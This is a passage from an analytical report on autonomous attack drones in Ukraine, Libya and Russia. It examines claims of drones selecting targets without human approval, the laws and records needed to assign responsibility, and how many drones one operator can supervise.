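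Irina Terekh, who heads Fire Point, the maker of the FP-2, likewise told UNN that a human should make the final decision. She also said that her company's system can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication. The technology in both drones would therefore allow an attack without a human decision, although the policy is for a human to make it.

A lost link is the obvious case where an army might find it necessary to let the software decide. An army that wanted its policy to apply even then could set its drones to abandon the attack if contact fails before an operator has marked a vehicle. Trucks would escape under that setting. The officer did not say which setting his unit uses.

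## The test near Chasiv Yar: ten drones with no connection to an operator

When a Hornet loses its link, its operator may lose the chance to approve an attack. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, has described a test in which nobody was meant to approve the attacks. In the test, Ukrainian forces sent ten small four-rotor drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and left software to choose the targets.

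He told the story at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, New Scientist published it on 10 June 2026 as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. MariaRosaria Taddeo, a professor at the institute, commented on the claim.

### What Kokhanovskyy described

The quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched an area for targets. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

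Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed", but the software must have had some list of things to attack, or the drones would have attacked trees and other objects. The result suggests that the list included people and vehicles. The press accounts do not give the list, the size of the area, the length of the search or what a drone did if it found nothing.

It is also unclear whether the drones had a connection before the search began. Craig S. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, understands that they had none once the search mode started, in which case an operator might have been able to recall a drone on the way. Kokhanovskyy's own words suggest that the drones never had a link. In either case, nobody could intervene during the search.

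### One source and no official confirmation

Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence that soldiers have died in such an attack, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the government-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. He supplied the technology, but no press account shows that he watched the test. He also wants Ukraine to change its rules on autonomous targeting, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), so he has a reason to present the test as a success. But a Ukrainian manufacturer has little to gain from inventing a story that could embarrass his government at its own embassy's event. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will.

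The date of the test is uncertain. Mako puts it around mid-2024, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* also gives 2024. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* places it about two years before the interview but "during a Ukrainian counteroffensive". Ukraine's large counteroffensive, which included fighting around Bakhmut, was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. An investigator would need the date to work out who was likely to be in the area.

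Other writers have since presented the claim as more certain than it is, including two who rely on the same interview. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, describes a single quadcopter that loitered for about ten minutes before attacking. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, presents the deaths of "at least two combatants" as established.

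A piloted drone inspecting the area after the test can film two bodies and a wrecked truck, but without footage of the same ground just before the test, nobody can be sure what caused the damage. Artillery and other drones also kill people and destroy trucks along this front. Two or three successful strikes would account for everything the crews found, so what happened to about seven of the drones is unknown.

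### What people chose, and what they could not see

According to Kokhanovskyy, the people who launched the drones chose an area, a time and whether to go ahead. The developers had presumably chosen what the software would recognise. The test fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, as reported in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

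The operators saw nothing after the search began, and perhaps nothing after launch. Any information they had about the area was at least ten minutes old when the drones arrived, and the search added more minutes. A person can walk 900 metres in ten minutes, compared with 24 metres in the 16-second target-lock example.

Nobody could cancel an attack, and Kokhanovskyy mentions no built-in rule that would have made a drone abort one. The only safeguard he describes is the boundary of the area, which offers far less protection when drones search for people than when Harpy searches for radars.

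The only public record of the test is one man's summary of what the piloted drones showed. Mako points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny.

### Wounded soldiers, medics and civilians

The law protects medical personnel, civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Software that detects people would classify all of them as people, so it could recognise everything correctly and still send a drone at someone the law protects.

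This risk grows quickly as more drones succeed. In an invented example, 20 people are in the search area, and three of them, two wounded soldiers and a medic, are legally protected from attack. Each drone that succeeds hits a different person, chosen at random. If three drones succeed, the chance that they hit only unprotected soldiers is 17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18, or about 60 percent, so the chance that they hit at least one protected person is about 40 percent. If all ten succeed, that chance rises to about 89 percent. Better recognition of human shapes would not lower either figure.

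The attack can also wound people whom later drones then detect. If the first drone injures two soldiers beside a truck, the second may detect them lying there a minute later, perhaps with a medic helping them. A pilot with video could see that the men were no longer fighting, but a drone in "Terminator mode", as Kokhanovskyy describes it, would attack them.

A defender of the test could compare it to mortar fire. Armies have long fired mortars at positions they can't see, and the shells also kill the wounded and medics and scatter more widely than a quadcopter. The comparison is a serious one if the Ukrainian crews knew that Russian soldiers occupied a particular trench and drew the search area tightly around it, because the drones would then have attacked a position that people had chosen. Even so, a mortar crew aims at the trench, whereas a searching drone steers towards each person it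 finds, including someone who has crawled out to surrender. If the area was simply a stretch of front, the comparison mostly fails, and the drones were more like anti-personnel mines. Most states have banned those mines, partly because they harm whoever comes along.

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), a booklet by Ukrainian military and academic lawyers, advises crews to use a drone to tell soldiers how to surrender safely. But a soldier cannot tell a piloted quadcopter from one that nobody is watching. If soldiers come to believe that they cannot surrender to some drones, fewer will risk surrendering to any.

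Designers might try to solve this with software that recognises medics and wounded people. But when the American company Vals AI gave 14 general AI systems a computer-generated battlefield image in an early test, leading systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). Vals AI did not test drone software, and a model trained for this one task might do better. Even so, a wounded man and a man lying in ambush can look much alike from above, and training cannot remove that ambiguity.

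Some civilians stay behind in front-line towns, though they may be rare in the fields between two armies. The launching side's own soldiers may also be in the attack area. UNIAN, relaying a report by Ars Technica, notes that such an attack needs careful planning because it risks friendly fire as well as civilian deaths. If Bondar is right that current drone software can't tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, the planners have to be certain that no Ukrainian patrol will enter the area.

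### Ukraine's rule on the final stage of an attack

Ukraine restricts weapons of this kind, but press reports differ on how far the restriction goes. Dev.ua, citing New Scientist's defence industry sources, reports that the government prohibits using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. UNITED24 Media reports a broader restriction, saying the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry has an internal instruction but no published policy. Outsiders could not then check the rule's exact wording or whether it already applied when the test took place.

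Under the narrower version, a Hornet hunting trucks could select one without the drone's operator because the target is a vehicle, even though the strike would probably kill the driver. The broader version would forbid this.

A ban on AI in the final stage, read literally, would also forbid target lock, at least against people, because software steers the drone at the end. Yet Ukraine's Ministry of Defence is buying and promoting target lock. The ministry reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026. In September, it tested drones with AI guidance together with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. According to Censor.net's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured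 vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts.

The ministry evidently takes the rule to cover who selects the target, not who steers the drone. That reading is sensible and fits how crews normally use target lock. But the ministry's wording, that a human makes the decision "on use", is looser. Brave1 told RBC-Ukraine that soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the function. A soldier who switches on automatic guidance has not necessarily chosen a particular vehicle. A clearer rule would require a person to mark the individual target before the software takes over.

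The Geneva Call booklet comes closer to such a rule. Two of its four authors are legal officers in the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and the defence ministry's lawyers advised them. It calls for meaningful human control over the choice of target and the moment of attack. It recommends using autonomous systems only where the level of civilian presence is known, monitoring is continuous and a person can intervene. It also recommends that crews keep video, telemetry and logs of commands. The test Kokhanovskyy described would meet almost none of these standards. However, the booklet is guidance, and Geneva Call lists it as training material, so it cannot replace the missing text of the ban.

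The booklet also recommends that an autonomous system return, shut down or neutralise itself if it loses communication. It does not class a drone with target lock as autonomous, because a person selects the target. But its checklist for all unmanned systems tells crews to activate an emergency termination mode before launch. A crew that sets this mode to trigger whenever the link fails gives up the main benefit of target lock. The booklet does not resolve this conflict.

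### The arguments for and against changing the rule

Other people at the embassy event indicated that government decision-makers were talking to defence companies about loosening the rules, according to Tom's Hardware. Later in June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that the next step would be cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He expected Russia to counter Ukraine's current drones eventually, and wanted something new ready by then. The quoted remark does not distinguish between equipment and people as targets.

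Kokhanovskyy says that existing restrictions have kept his project from moving forward since the test. He is now planning an interceptor battery that still has a person at the last step.

The developers' best humanitarian argument is that a drone that needs no operator keeps crews out of danger. Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian drone crews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. But in the same interview Fedorov, then digital minister, described an earlier step that would let an operator fly a battlefield drone from any city in the country. That would also take the crew out of danger, and a person would still choose the target. Remote control does not work if jamming cuts the link, so the case for full autonomy depends on jamming.

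According to Tom's Hardware, an academic told New Scientist that the news was horrendous and a theft of human dignity. The idea is that a person should not die because software matched a pattern, without any human having judged that the death was justified. Critics can reply that a shell doesn't judge its victims either, and that a soldier killed by one is no better off. That reply has some force, but the gunner at least had a reason to fire at that place. The dignity argument has a bigger problem with vehicles, because it is hard to see why it should rule out a drone that searches for soldiers but accept one that searches for trucks with soldiers inside. The legal objection avoids this problem, because a truck driver who wants to surrender can leave the truck, while the software still detects a wounded soldier as a human shape.

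Another academic concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is more effective militarily. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Two soldiers and a truck is an unremarkable result for ten drones if the claimed hit rates for target lock are roughly right. But nobody has published how many targets were in the area, so the result can't be compared fairly with that of pilots. The restrictions that Kokhanovskyy blames could also explain why the army did not adopt the method. A Ukrainian commander quoted by UNIAN said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. He cited care for civilians and the law as the reason, not a better hit rate.

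Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, criticizes the rule for a different reason. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This is a fair warning about a pilot who approves one green square after another, but it applies much less to a pilot who finds a truck in the video and marks it without a prompt. If approval has become a reflex, an army can give the pilot more time or a better picture instead of removing the pilot.

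The UNITED24 Media article asks whether a country fighting for survival should have to justify using such weapons at all. Hoskins himself expects a state under existential threat to use "whatever means possible". Many Ukrainians can reasonably resent lectures from countries that face no invasion, especially when the alternative to a drone is sending a soldier. But the law of armed conflict binds defender and aggressor equally, and it protects people whom neither government consulted, including Ukrainians who live near the front.

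Ukraine could still loosen the rule for interceptors that attack unmanned aircraft, which have nobody on board who could surrender. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, suggested Ukraine is close to completing highly automated interceptors. Ukraine could also allow drones to search for radars or launchers in small areas that someone has just checked. Letting drones search for people without a link is much harder to justify, because something that would make an attack unlawful, such as the target being wounded or raising their hands, can happen after the last human decision.

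## The Kargu-2 in Libya and Russia's V2U: establishing afterwards who chose the target

Kokhanovskyy volunteered that software had chosen the targets near Chasiv Yar. After most strikes, nobody volunteers this information, and investigators have to infer it from wreckage, witnesses and whatever the attacker agrees to hand over. The best-known attempt, which concerned a Turkish drone in Libya, did not establish whether a person or software had chosen the target.

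### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned defence company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. In March 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reports to the Security Council, covered the fighting in its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*.

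*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the law of war, reprints the key paragraphs of the Panel's report. The Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

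The wording supports less than several news outlets claimed when they reported that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. Because of the "or", the larger aircraft may have carried out any particular attack. A drone that doesn't *require* a link to attack may still have one, with an operator using it, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator. James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová also reprints, pointed out that the Panel never stated outright that drones had killed anyone without human supervision.

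Vincent also took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the original paragraph, the phrase directly follows a mention of Pantsir air defence systems and most naturally refers to them. The Panel gave no figure for people killed by the Kargu-2 in these paragraphs.

### Why nobody could settle it

Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reports that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. Because of the war and the pandemic, the Panel gathered its evidence mostly at a distance and relied largely on testimony and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, from a French military affairs site, questions how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could establish that they flew autonomously.

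Intercepting the drone's signals would have only partly helped investigators establish who chose the target. If a listening post had recorded no signals during a dive, they could infer that nobody was steering the drone at that point, but not that the drone had chosen its own target. A drone with target lock also needs no signals during its dive, and its target is chosen by a pilot. To distinguish between these cases, investigators would need to know what passed over the link earlier in the flight.

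Witnesses on the ground could not have told autonomous from manual use either. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that autonomy is a matter of programming and that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". He still thought the Panel's wording heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that we don't necessarily know if it was. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers took part in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a drone.

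The Panel's paragraphs therefore describe what the weapon could supposedly do, but do not show what an operator saw, whether anyone had marked a particular vehicle, or whether anyone could have called off the attack.

STM denied that its drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel at any time before the attack, according to EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, acknowledged in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could technically field an autonomous Kargu, but said that a human always gives the final order and that Turkish forces never attack a target they cannot identify with complete certainty.

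Both men had an obvious interest in the answer, and neither cited a recording or log in these reported remarks. The public could only weigh their denials against one anonymous source. Aviation Week noted that STM's own website described how the Kargu-2 operates in an autonomous mode.

STM has since spoken much more openly about autonomy. According to STM (2026), 20 Kargus took off under one operator's control at a Turkish exercise in May 2026, detected and classified targets themselves, and attacked with live warheads. Güleryüz called it the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The company also described the targets as "designated", so people may have picked them beforehand. The exercise is good evidence of what STM now sells but doesn't establish how anyone used an older Kargu in 2020.

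### What captured hardware shows about the V2U

Investigators have been able to examine captured hardware from Russia's V2U attack drone. Partly from this evidence, Ukrainian military intelligence concluded that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described an unnamed Russian drone that closely matches the V2U. It reportedly carries a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres and has a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder, a drive of more than 100 gigabytes, and a compact computer that can process video on board, the Jetson from the American company NVIDIA.

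A Ukrainian radio specialist saw six V2U drones flying together with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another. The institute reports that the drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, selects a target and does not require an operator to authorise the strike. As in Libya, this does not establish that no operator was involved.

The parts are better evidence of what the drone can do than of what it did. A small computer that processes video could recognise vehicles or match the landscape to a map. The large drive might hold terrain images, flight recordings or both, and investigators would have to read it to find out.

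A missing radio would be more revealing, because investigators who recovered a largely intact drone with no receiver could conclude that nobody had been able to approve its attack in flight. But most attack drones explode, so a receiver missing from the fragments may have been destroyed. If investigators do find a receiver, an operator could have been in contact with the drone, but the link may have been jammed when the drone chose its target.

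Readable software would help more, because a programmer could check whether the drone waits for approval before it attacks. But the software would show how the drone normally behaves, not necessarily how it was set that day. Someone might also have chosen the target before launch by loading a building's coordinates or photograph. A drone that flies to that building and recognises it is carrying out a human's choice, but its wreck might contain the same camera, computer and recognition software as the wreck of a drone that selected its own target.

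The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. At that rate, investigators could compare hundreds of wrecks in a month. If none of the intact ones had a receiver, investigators would learn a great deal about how Russia uses the weapon, but they still could not establish who chose the car that one particular drone hit.

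### The Molfar study of Russian long-range weapons

In a November 2026 study, the Ukrainian investigative group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN explain how cheap this hardware has become. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground, using a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and contains a 1980s processor. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Russia puts one, in a module called Susanin, into its Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones.

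Computers of similar power can keep a drone on course for a target an operator has chosen. Stronger ones, such as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify possible targets, which in theory an operator then confirms. According to Molfar and AIN, that confirmation could be removed with existing hardware and software, which can already carry out every step without an operator.

If a human's approval is only a step in the software, an investigator may not be able to tell from a drone's circuit board whether an operator approved the strike or the drone had no operator.

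The study also gives a reason for Russia to want drones that find their own targets. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a long chain of radio relays, Russia can use its long-range weapons only against places whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that searches an area for itself could attack moving targets. Molfar and AIN conclude that Russia is deliberately heading in this direction, citing patents on recognising military equipment and talks in 2023 about a guidance system for FPV drones. This evidence shows what Russian developers were trying to build, but not how any particular strike happened. Molfar is also a Ukrainian group investigating its country's enemy, though its point about the confirmation step applies to any army's drones.

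The study suggests that large numbers of cheap weapons would make up for a hypothetical 25 percent error rate. That may be true for an attacker who only counts destroyed targets, but for the people nearby, more drones with the same error rate would mean more mistakes, with 250 in every 1,000 attacks.

### What a useful record would hold

To establish who chose a target, an investigator mainly needs evidence from the moment one object became the target. Where that evidence survives depends on whether the drone was still in contact with its operator.

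| Record | Where it can survive | What it would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Launch order, with permitted area, time and target types | Launch site or headquarters | What a person authorised |
| Software version and settings | Launch site, if the crew copies them before take-off | What the drone could recognise and whether it needed approval |
| Video, operator's commands and time of link loss | Launch site, up to the loss of contact | What the operator saw and marked |
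| Abort attempts | Launch site for the command sent; often only the drone for whether it arrived | Whether someone tried to stop the attack and why it failed |
| Image and score at selection | Launch site if the drone sent them in time; otherwise only the drone | What was selected, and on what evidence |
| Last images before impact | Only the drone, unless its link lasted; a nearby drone may film the strike | Whether the drone hit the object selected |

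With target lock, the pilot marks the target while the video still works, so the launch site can keep most of this record. If software selects a target after the link fails, the image and the score exist only on the drone, which is about to explode. The record is therefore likely to be poorest in the cases where people will argue most about who chose the target.

The score is the software's reported confidence in a match. Devitt gives the example of software that reports 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the object fits what the software learned, and fog or cardboard wheels could make it badly wrong. Without the image, an investigator cannot tell from the score whether the object was a truck, a bus or scenery.

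Sending a small record before contact ends would solve part of the problem. Suppose a selection image is 50 kilobytes, a short text entry is 1 kilobyte, and a weak link carries 10 kilobits per second. The text entry would take 0.8 seconds to send and the image 40 seconds. A drone 16 seconds from impact could report what it had selected and with what score, but could not send the image. If the link were good enough to send the image in time, an operator could look at it too, and the army would have to explain why nobody asked for approval.

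Devitt expects an autonomous system to record its actions while out of contact and give the commander the record once contact returns. This works for a submarine or a reconnaissance drone, but a one-way attack drone usually never regains contact. STM says its swarming Kargus exchange information about targets in flight, so one could in principle carry a copy of another's record, though at least one would have to survive.

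### Flight recorders and pilots' video

An airliner's flight recorder is built to preserve data when the aircraft is destroyed, but a drone with a 3-kilogram warhead can hardly carry one. Regulators require the recorder to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and this protection usually makes it weigh several kilograms. A lighter memory unit might survive some explosions, but nobody could count on it.

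Recovering a recorder is also harder in war. After an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the manufacturer and operator can take part. An attack drone's recorder would land among the people the drone had attacked. The army that launched the drone would not want the enemy to learn how its software works, so it would probably encrypt the recording. The people attacked, who have the strongest reason to read the recording, would then need the attacker's help to do so.

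A more recent aviation rule fits drones better. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014, governments agreed that newer large airliners in distress should transmit their position at least once a minute. The aircraft sends a few important facts while it still can, so that investigators don't have to rely entirely on finding the flight recorder.

A piloted strike produces video of what the pilot saw, which neither kind of recorder provides. If the crew saves it, an investigator can see what was on the screen when the pilot marked the target, including whether a bystander was visible. The recording stops when the link is lost, and an army that publishes its strikes can leave out the ones that went wrong. But the enemy can also intercept the video and keep a copy, as happened with the Ukrainian FPV attack. If the drone transmits nothing, no such copy exists, and the investigator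 depends on the attacker's own files.

An army could make those files harder to alter unnoticed without publishing them. On the day of each launch, it could give an independent body a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. The body would learn nothing about the software or the target. If a court later obtained the file, it could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had edited the file after the strike. The fingerprint would not reveal whether the crew had entered false information in the first place.

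### Which rules require a record

No treaty on the law of armed conflict specifically requires a weapon to record why it selected a target. States must investigate suspected war crimes by their forces, but that duty doesn't specify what data a drone must save. Many states must also review new weapons for legality before using them. Reviewers can check whether a drone keeps useful records, but they assess the weapon, not a particular strike.

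Some national policies go further. According to Devitt, Australia's system of control for autonomous weapons requires an auditable trail of decision-making and allows an evaluation after any use of force. The trail covers human decisions from design to deployment, but Devitt does not mention a requirement to keep the image on which the software acted. The Geneva Call booklet's advice to Ukrainian crews on keeping records is not binding.

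Principles are much more common than specifications. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that government policies on responsible military AI generally call for systems to be traceable and explainable. A developer could meet a loosely worded principle by keeping a good archive of test results, even if the drone saves nothing about its last flight.

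An earlier version of the United Nations draft called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Negotiators later deleted the passage. In a statement to the talks, Human Rights Watch urged them to restore it because it considers these characteristics essential to meaningful human control.

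Human Rights Watch is right that the deletion matters. A commander who can't find out why last week's drone hit a barn has little basis for deciding whether to launch another today. But the deleted words would not have guaranteed a usable record. They would have let the people using the weapon trace its effects, but not an outside investigator or a victim's family, and they did not specify what to save or for how long. States could also have disagreed about what "explainable" meant, since engineers often cannot give a simple reason for what image-recognition software does. A requirement to keep the launch limits, software version and selection image would be easier to check, because an inspector could see whether the files exist.

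Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal in August 2026 that the United States should promote international standards on testing, evaluation and accountability for autonomous systems. He did not list what a drone should record.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were arguing about who would answer for such an attack long before the Kargu-2 existed. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. But if the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and operators may be unable to predict that behaviour even in principle. Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame them, even though there is nobody else to blame.

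Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and asked who would be guilty of the war crime. The programmers might have warned that the system could make choices they had not foreseen. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose that target and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons.

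Today's drones are much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. Software that matches shapes to the category "truck" does not act deliberately, and people decide what it looks for and where. This weakens Sparrow's case against blaming the officer. Matthias's point about prediction is less affected, since a commander may know how often the software fails without knowing which vehicle it will misidentify.

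Lawyers often reply that there is no accountability gap. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they employ, including those that operate unsupervised. They can meet their duties by limiting where and when the weapon operates, for instance to places where they expect no civilians. On this view, a commander who cannot predict what a drone will do in a town should not launch it there, and is to blame if they do.

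Devitt proposes an advance control directive that would divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander before launch. It would also describe the weapon and the conditions it needs, list the missions it may carry out, and specify what the weapon must record for a later review. A team of lawyers, engineers and operational experts would help the commander prepare the directive, and a more senior commander might have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility.

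Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her medical model. Researchers have found that patients' advance directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited and will not change its mind. But it may still encounter a situation that the people who wrote its directive never imagined, which is common in war.

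Her account also makes the commander's responsibility depend on being properly informed. Someone who decides on incomplete or misleading information has not decided freely, just as a badly informed patient has not really consented. If a manufacturer quoted a 2 percent error rate and the commander launched in snow without knowing the rate was measured in summer, part of the blame should move to the manufacturer. A directive therefore ought to include the test results the commander was shown, as well as the commander's signature.

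Hepworth and colleagues similarly argue for human command in place of constant control. Many Western armies let a senior officer set the aim and the limits while subordinates decide how to act. The comparison with drones is attractive but imperfect, because a lieutenant who hits the wrong house can usually be asked why, whereas after a drone explodes investigators have to rely on the record.

### Do the replies work without a record?

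Suppose a directive allows drones to search two kilometres of road for military trucks for ten minutes, and a minibus on that road is destroyed. An operator may have marked the minibus by mistake before the link failed. The software may have taken it for a truck, or a clock fault may have let the drone search long after the ten minutes ended. Artillery may have hit the minibus instead. These explanations implicate different people, and without a record of the flight an investigator may be unable to tell which is correct.

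The directive survives because it was never on the drone. It is meant to establish who is responsible, but on its own it may mainly protect the commander. It proves that the commander authorised attacks on trucks but cannot show whether the drone kept to those limits, so everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else.

An army could avoid this by making the commander answer for whatever the drone hits, whoever was at fault. That rule needs much less evidence, only proof that the drone came from the commander's unit and caused the damage. It is a reasonable basis for discipline or compensation, but a criminal court will normally require proof of what the accused knew or intended, and convicting a commander who did everything that could reasonably be expected would again raise Sparrow's worry about fairness.

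In Libya, even this limited evidence is not public. The Panel described the drones as supporting the Tripoli government's forces, while Demir defended the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces. The public evidence does not identify who launched any particular Kargu-2. Even if Nasu is correct that a commander is always accountable, nobody can hold that commander to account without knowing who it was.

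Armies investigate shelling even though artillery shells carry no recorder. A shell goes roughly where the gun was pointed, so the firing data indicate what the crew was aiming at. The launch data for a searching drone indicate only an area and a type of target, so an investigator also needs the selection image to establish what the drone was aiming at.

Records would not completely answer Matthias. A perfect log might show that the software scored a wounded man highly as an enemy soldier for reasons no engineer had foreseen, and blaming the commander for that first death could still be unfair. Once the army has seen the log, however, the failure is foreseeable, and the next commander who launches the same software in similar conditions has a much weaker excuse. Nasu warns that using a system while knowing that it cannot spare people who surrender may amount to an order to give no quarter,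 which the law forbids, but an army that keeps no records can go on claiming that it did not know of the problem.

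## Swarm trials: how many drones one person can supervise

Even a complete flight record may show that the operator never looked at the target, because another drone needed attention at the same moment. In most of the attacks described so far, one pilot watched one drone. Armies now want one person to run many drones. The number a person can handle before performance falls is called fan-out.

### Fan-out and waiting time

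Fan-out depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without its operator, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes, it flies unattended for the other 105 seconds. In that time the operator can attend to 105 ÷ 15 = 7 other drones. Adding the first drone gives a fan-out of 8.

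Experimental results vary widely. In *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people working remotely with search and rescue robots, the fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate at once) was 1.66, and it rose to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. An early study of simulated search robots, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), found that adding robots beyond about 8 brought little benefit. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues conclude in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that the limit varies too much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour for any single number to be useful.

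Researchers still use the formula to plan trials. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones, used it to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 drones. In its pilot studies, each drone needed the pilot's attention about once every 263 seconds. Taking over a drone by hand took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to understand the situation. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones.

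The basic formula assumes that drones need attention one after another. In practice two may need it at once, and the second has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 15 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 8 to 4.5. Cummings and Mitchell counted three kinds of waiting: the time a drone spends in a queue, the time the operator needs to switch from one drone to another, and the time lost before the operator notices that a drone needs help. In their simulations, waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, capacity was 36 percent lower than the basic formula predicted, because operators lost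 track of what was happening.

Average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person looking after ten laboratory robots would be busy only 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can go unanswered. Unlike a laboratory robot, a drone diving at a truck cannot pause until somebody responds.

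### Twenty drones and one operator

The figures in this example are illustrative, but the number of drones is realistic. STM says that 20 of its Kargu drones took off under one operator's control in May 2026.

Suppose each of the 20 drones reports one possible target every two minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each report. The drones then send ten reports a minute, which take 150 seconds to check, so one person can check only 4 reports in 10.

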